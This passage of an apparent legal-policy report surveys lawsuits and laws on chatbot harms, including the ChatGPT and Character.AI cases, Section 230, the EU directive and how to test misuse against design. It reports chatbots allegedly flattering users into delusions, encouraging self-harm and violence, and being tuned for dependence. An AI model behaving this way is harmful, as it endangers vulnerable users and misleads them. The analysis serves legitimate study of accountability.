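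Courts have disagreed about social media in the same way. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed function was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending this function-by-function approach to chatbots. The approach suits chatbots fairly well because an age check or a parental control is a recognisable part of a product, even if a conversation about philosophy isn't.

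### The ChatGPT cases

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court over his chats with ChatGPT. His mother's estate is suing over the same chats in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases overlapped. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

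Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective, but he reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged violence in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI might have known about one danger and not the other, which would affect whether it should have warned people. A court could therefore hold OpenAI responsible for one death and not the other, even though both followed from the same conversations.

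The largest group of cases is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, in San Francisco. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated 12 lawsuits from around California, including those of the Raines, Allan Brooks and the Shamblins. Coordination puts a single judge in charge of preparing the cases for trial, so OpenAI doesn't have to hand over the same documents 12 times and courts don't contradict one another. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, but Matthew Raine and the bank acting for the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued months before most of the others, and the order put their case on hold until the courts had chosen a judge.

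*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. By December there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and Focal News still described whether a chatbot is a product or a service as a central question.

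The accusations about design are similar across the cases, but what OpenAI can say about the user differs. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems, that ChatGPT led him unprompted into dark philosophical conversations, and that a police investigation found no emotional or family cause. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to a history of mental health problems, as it does with Raine, and it would be hard to argue that he misused ChatGPT. His father also says that Mathias would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk, which a failure-to-warn claim requires.

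Much of the other families' evidence concerns GPT-4o, but Mathias's suicidal messages date from late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI was due to retire that model from ChatGPT. His father may therefore have to show that a newer model had the same faults, even though OpenAI was reporting large improvements at the time. But by then OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that teenagers confided in ChatGPT.

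### Immunity and free speech

Companies have two defences that would end a case before a court considered whether misuse or design was to blame. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. It fits chatbots poorly because neither the user nor any other customer wrote the replies. A company could argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, but newspaper columnists also draw on other people's writing and can still be liable for what they publish.

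The First Amendment's protection of free speech is potentially a better defence. Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, according to National Law Review. That wording leaves room for a later court to hold that it is. OpenAI has since raised free speech in the Florida State University litigation.

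Both defences depend on whether the design or the content caused the harm, and judges in the social media cases have had the most practice at separating the two. *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (Law360, 2025) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees hundreds of these cases in Los Angeles, ruled in 2025 that a platform is not liable in negligence for allowing certain content to appear, but may be liable for how it designed its features. Meta replied that these cases were really about content, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) rejected that argument in November.

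### What the social media cases test

In a case brought by K.G.M., a young user, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury did not consider her product liability claims because the court had held that the platforms were not products. So OpenAI could win its argument that ChatGPT is a service and still lose a negligence case over the same design.

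On June 9 the trial court refused to overturn the multimillion-dollar verdict against Meta and YouTube. The companies had mainly argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims. In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner points out that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule on these questions, and that courts may treat language models differently from social media.

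A social network can show the same videos with or without autoplay, so a jury can at least imagine changing the design while leaving the content alone. Design and content are much harder to separate in a chatbot. If ChatGPT tells a lonely teenager that only it truly knows him, the sentence is content, but the tendency to write such sentences is a product of training. Memory, age checks and session limits are easy to separate from what a chatbot writes. Sycophancy, which has some of the best experimental evidence behind it, is probably the hardest of the challenged features to separate, because removing the flattery from a reply changes what the reply says.

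A chatbot company has better grounds than Meta to argue that the plaintiffs are attacking words. But its own model wrote those words, so it can't easily use Section 230 to blame them on someone else. A court that wanted to preserve the distinction could ask whether the complaint is about a general tendency, such as agreeing with users whatever they believe, or about a particular opinion the chatbot expressed. Conway's phrase about "ideas or expressions" seems to support this approach, though she didn't have to work it out.

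Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 is weaker evidence. The states had sued in 2023 over features that allegedly drove children to use Instagram and Facebook excessively. On August 10 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop a trial due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). Meta's decision to settle suggests it took the risk of losing seriously. But companies also settle to avoid costs and embarrassment, and a settlement doesn't determine what caused the harm.

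The companies won a different kind of case in November 2026, when a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The districts said the platforms were addictive by design, much as K.G.M. did, but they wanted money for their own costs. They said distracted and disruptive students had made them spend more on discipline, staff training and dealing with parents, as Insurance Journal reported when Kuhl dismissed the claims in 2024.

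Kuhl let a user's case go to a jury but threw out the districts' cases, although the accusations about design were similar. The obvious difference is who was suing. The appeal ruling therefore limits how far a company is responsible to anyone other than its users, but it is little evidence that the design is harmless. That limit is disputed, since a federal judge in Oakland refused in February 2026 to dismiss a Kentucky school district's similar claims (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026)). A school or employer seeking to recover the cost of someone else's dependence on a chatbot may have a harder case than the person who became dependent.

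### Suing over the safety claims

States can avoid much of the argument about misuse by suing over what a company said. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They emphasize what OpenAI told parents, and they object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

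Whether a company's claim was false doesn't depend on what the customer later does. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for 13-year-olds despite good evidence to the contrary, it could not defend that claim by showing that one of those children disguised his questions as fiction. States also don't usually have to prove that a deceptive claim led to a particular injury, so they may avoid the hardest question for the Raines, which is whether a different ChatGPT would have saved their son. But these suits are poorly suited to compensating any one family and may never establish what caused a death.

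Deception claims could still fail. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", but courts tend to forgive vague praise, and that phrase may be too vague to disprove. An age rating is a more specific claim. OpenAI can also point to the warnings in its terms, but these would not necessarily cancel a reassurance that many more people saw.

The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependence. This strong version of the design view requires evidence of motive, but the states could presumably win on the safety claims without proving it. The eight suits carry less weight than their number suggests, because the states use the same lawyers and large parts of the complaints are identical. With Florida's suit, nine state courts may now judge many of the same claims separately, and they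 could disagree.

### Laws that settle the question in advance

American courts are working out how old rules apply to chatbots one case at a time. Legislators can instead decide in advance what counts as a product, which misuse a maker must plan for and which designs it may not use.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by the same date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would be much less useful in Europe. It makes companies liable for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, so the limit on liability in OpenAI's terms would not apply.

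Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. This resembles the consumer expectations test but leaves less room to object that the technology is complicated. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the victim can show that one is likely, the court must presume it exists, though the company can then try to rebut the presumption. A victim's own fault can still reduce what the company owes.

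The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. European companies will surely argue that a chatbot's replies are information too, which would raise the American question about design and content again. The rules also don't cover earlier products, and lawyers may disagree about when an updated chatbot counts as a new one.

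The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Their responsibility therefore extends beyond the uses they intended. But "high-risk" mainly means uses such as hiring, credit and education, so a general chatbot will often fall outside the category, and EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027.

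A different part of the Act is more relevant to companion chatbots and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those whose makers intend it. Regulators would still have to prove the harm, which researchers have found difficult.

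California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots, so a company can't avoid it merely by saying that it never meant its chatbot to be a companion.

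Another California law that took effect on the same day prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI couldn't escape liability by saying that nobody chose the words ChatGPT wrote. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame the user, so the law leaves open whether a harm came from misuse or design.

A few rules target dependence directly. Washington state passed a law in 2026 against manipulative techniques that keep minors attached to companion chatbots. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would bar providers of human-like chatbots from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction. A ban on a design goal can be hard to enforce, because a company could sincerely deny having that goal while continuing to release whichever version of its chatbot brought the most people back.

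## What evidence would tell misuse from design

A regulator enforcing a ban like China's, or a court hearing a family's claim, needs evidence that separates the effects of a chatbot's design from those of its users' behaviour. The misuse view and the design view predict different results. The table gives both in a starker form than most people hold. On the misuse view, harm depends only on who uses a chatbot and how, while on the design view it depends mainly on how the company built it. In each row, a result that fits one view counts against the other.

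| Evidence | What the misuse view predicts | What the design view predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random changes to the design | Similar people come to harm equally often with either version | Fewer people come to harm with the safer version |
| Changes to a model over time | Harm rises and falls with who is using the chatbot and for what | Harm rises and falls with the model, even if the users stay the same |
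| Identical users on different products | They end up in much the same state on any product | They fare better on some products than on others |
| Removing one reward signal from training | The replies may change, but the amount of harm doesn't | Harmful replies and actual harm both become rarer |
| Internal company records | Careful tests found no danger in the disputed features, and staff traced later harm to users who evaded safeguards | Tests or staff linked a feature to harm, and the company kept it |

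The results could easily fall between the misuse and design views. If a safer version of a chatbot halved the harm among people with a history of psychosis and made no difference to anyone else, that would refute the view that harm is purely misuse, but illness would still matter. A good test therefore records who the users are and what they do, as well as which version they have. A finding of no difference counts against the design view only if the test was large enough and the versions differed enough. So far, audits of different products have measured only the chatbots' replies, because they use simulated users, who can't be harmed.

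Only a developer can remove a reward signal from a commercial chatbot. Its engineers would train two copies that differ only in whether thumbs-up ratings are rewarded, then give each copy to a random group of users. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's watchdog, sycophancy has no universal off switch, and reducing it requires companies to adjust reward signals, system prompts and other settings. So if the copy trained without the thumbs-up reward still flattered users, training could still be the cause, because other raters' preferences could be producing the flattery. Training runs also differ by chance, so the engineers should train several copies of each kind.

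The strong version of the design view depends on what a company knew, and internal records are the best evidence of that. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists questions that such records could answer. Has the company compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which kept more users? Does executives' pay depend on user growth, or on how many messages people send each day? Who approved each release? A record showing that flattery kept people coming back would not prove the strong version unless staff also knew that the flattery was hurting users.

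### A sudden update as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, without a researcher arranging it. A sudden model update can work this way because it changes the chatbot while the users remain the same people.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an obvious test case, because the company withdrew it within days of releasing it. Researchers would count some sign of harm, such as messages that suggest a delusion, before the update, during it and after the withdrawal. They would also count the same sign among users of another company's chatbot, to allow for anything that affected everybody, such as a holiday or a frightening news story. These invented figures give the number of users per 100,000 who show such signs each day.

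| | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Rival chatbot | 6 | 7 | 7 |

During the update, ChatGPT's figure rose by 3 and the rival's by 1. If ChatGPT's would have risen by 1 anyway, the update added the other 2. The figures after the withdrawal fit this, because both were then 1 above where they started. But the rival's figure rose by a sixth, and if ChatGPT's would also have risen by a sixth, to 11.7, the update added only 1.3. These six numbers don't show which assumption is right, although a long record of how the two products' figures moved together before April would help.

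The real update would be harder to interpret. It changed more than flattery, so researchers might be able to link harm to the update without knowing whether flattery caused it. The previous version was already sycophantic, so they would be comparing a lot of flattery with somewhat less. Many delusions take weeks to develop, so finding no effect over a few days would mean little, and some of the harm might appear only after the update was withdrawn. Once people had heard that ChatGPT would praise an idea for a soggy cereal cafe, some of them presumably typed in absurd ideas to see how it would respond, and software used to detect delusions could have counted these as real cases.

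Some people also use both products, and the rival might have changed its model that week without announcing it. Following the same accounts throughout would at least keep new users from distorting the comparison.

OpenAI may have better evidence than a natural experiment would provide. It ran an A/B test of the update before releasing it, so it had comparable groups of users with and without the flattering version. If it kept the chats from both groups, it could now use the software it built later to search them for signs of distress.

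### How many people a test would need

Suppose a company wants to know whether a safer design would reduce the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate, to 0.05%. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if the fall is real. It also tests at the 5% level, so that if the two designs were equally safe, it would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of people it needs in each group:

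n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Adding them and squaring the sum gives 2.8² = 7.84. With p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.0005, the term in square brackets is about 0.0012 and the squared difference is 0.00000004, so each group needs about 235,000 people.

With 235,000 people in each group, about 165 would show signs of psychosis or mania under the old design and about 118 under the new one, a difference of 47. Chance alone typically shifts that difference by about 17 in either direction, so the company could usually detect a real difference of 47. With 1,000 people in each group, it would expect fewer than one case in either, too few to compare the designs.

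A trial of 470,000 people would be about 230 times the size of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which was large by academic standards. Academics couldn't realistically recruit and pay that many people, but a company with a billion weekly users would need to include fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

Those figures assume that the company's software identifies every case correctly. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, the company would be comparing rates of about 0.17% and 0.15% and would need roughly 630,000 people in each group. Deaths are rarer still, so detecting a fall from 10 per million users to 7 would take about 15 million people in each group, which only a few companies could manage.

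The company would also have to measure the effects on users, which its own data may not show. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions spirits will have fewer conversations about spirits, even if its users believe in them as firmly as ever. The company would also struggle to tell from its data whether a user had died or lost interest. A serious test would need follow-up surveys or, with users' consent, medical records.

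### Should companies run these tests?

Companies already give people different versions of a chatbot to see which one they come back to. Counting users' crises in the same tests would expose nobody to a new danger, even though one version may make people ill. A gradual release is probably the easiest test to defend. If a new safeguard will take weeks to reach everyone anyway, the company can choose at random who gets it first.

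Making a chatbot more flattering to see who breaks down would be indefensible. A test is harder to judge when staff begin to suspect halfway through that one version is hurting people. Medical researchers often appoint an outside board that reviews early results and can stop a trial, and a chatbot company could do the same. The company should also ask for consent, because accepting the terms of use isn't really consent.

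Companies have some reason to fear publishing such tests. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that nearly 700,000 people saw, to find out whether it affected what they wrote. When the results came out in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook hadn't asked users for permission. Their complaint was fair, but other companies may have learned not to publish their experiments.

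Secrecy is worse when the results concern harm. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta found in 2020 that people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely after a week without Facebook, then ended the project without publishing the finding. Meta says the study's method was flawed. That may be true, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do, but outsiders can't check without seeing the study.

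Lawsuits can make this worse by giving companies a reason not to count users in crisis, since the count may help a plaintiff. Registering a test's plan publicly before the test starts, as Kirk and colleagues did with their trial, is a partial remedy because people will then notice if the results never appear.

### From a higher risk to one person's death

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed a particular person). A large experiment can establish general causation, but it can't show why Adam Raine died.

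Suppose a trial confirmed the fall from 0.07% to 0.05%. Of every 100 people who showed signs of psychosis or mania with the old design, about 29 would not have shown them with the new one, but nobody could tell which 29. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. In some courts, statistics alone can meet that standard if the risk at least doubled. A design could therefore cause thousands of cases without any single victim being able to prove it from statistics. But the 29% is an average, and it could be much higher for a vulnerable person who used the chatbot for hours every night.

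Judging an individual case requires evidence about that individual. Full chat logs show who raised an idea first and how the other side responded. If a chatbot proposed a step that the user had never mentioned, and he wrote an hour later that he had taken it, that is strong evidence that the chatbot influenced that step, whatever the average risk across users. If he described a settled plan in his first message, the chatbot's influence was probably smaller. Experts could also give a version of the chatbot with firmer instructions the log up to a crucial message to see how it would have replied, but they would still have to guess what the user would have done next. A log also leaves out whatever he told his friends or another chatbot.

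Timing is most useful as evidence when something interrupts the conversations. If a man's delusions faded during two weeks without his phone and came back when he returned to ChatGPT, the chatbot is a more likely cause than if the delusions had continued throughout. But he may have returned to it because he was already getting worse.

A medical history can show how ill someone was before he used a chatbot and how any earlier episodes went. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could reply that bipolar disorder can cause delusions without a chatbot. If his records showed several milder episodes before he used ChatGPT, his lawyers could answer that he had never been so ill before. That would suggest that ChatGPT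 contributed but not prove it, because bipolar disorder can get worse by itself.

Plaintiffs may have to give up a lot of privacy for this kind of evidence. In the social media cases, the companies and the teenagers suing them have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home could well cause depression, and a jury might wrongly assume that the app therefore didn't contribute to it.

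### Getting hold of company data

Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders have to trust the usage figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Lawsuits may be the best way to check them, because each side has to hand over relevant documents during discovery. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases to ask for internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Other cases may also bring out such documents, since Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States.

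So far the public has mostly seen allegations about internal documents. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). Florida's suit similarly accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If those warnings exist in writing, discovery should turn them up, but it may take a while. Judge Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

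Discovery also depends on what a company has kept. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright have accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. They also accuse it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content. Deleting old chats can protect users' privacy, but it could also make it impossible to study the April 2025 update.

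Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers under attorney-client privilege. In the social media litigation, a federal judge ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents it had claimed were privileged. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

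Regulators can demand records without first proving that a chatbot harmed any particular person. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general. The subpoena covers user engagement, retention and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Those records could help show whether OpenAI knew that flattery kept people coming back. OpenAI has confirmed it is working with the states.

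The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Telecompaper, *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*). It is reportedly preparing to request documents and testimony from executives (Slashdot, *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks*, 2026). Investigators usually keep what they obtain confidential until they sue, settle or publish a report.

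Independent researchers have less power to demand evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to mental health. Legislators wrote the law with social networks and search engines in mind, so it fits ChatGPT's web search better than its private conversations. Otherwise, researchers mostly rely on a company's cooperation, as in OpenAI's trial with MIT, or on chats that users share.

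The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in November 2025 and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land. That is consistent with sycophancy, but some of those answers may have been to routine requests, such as whether ChatGPT could fix a user's spelling. The conversations alone also don't show what happened to the users afterwards.
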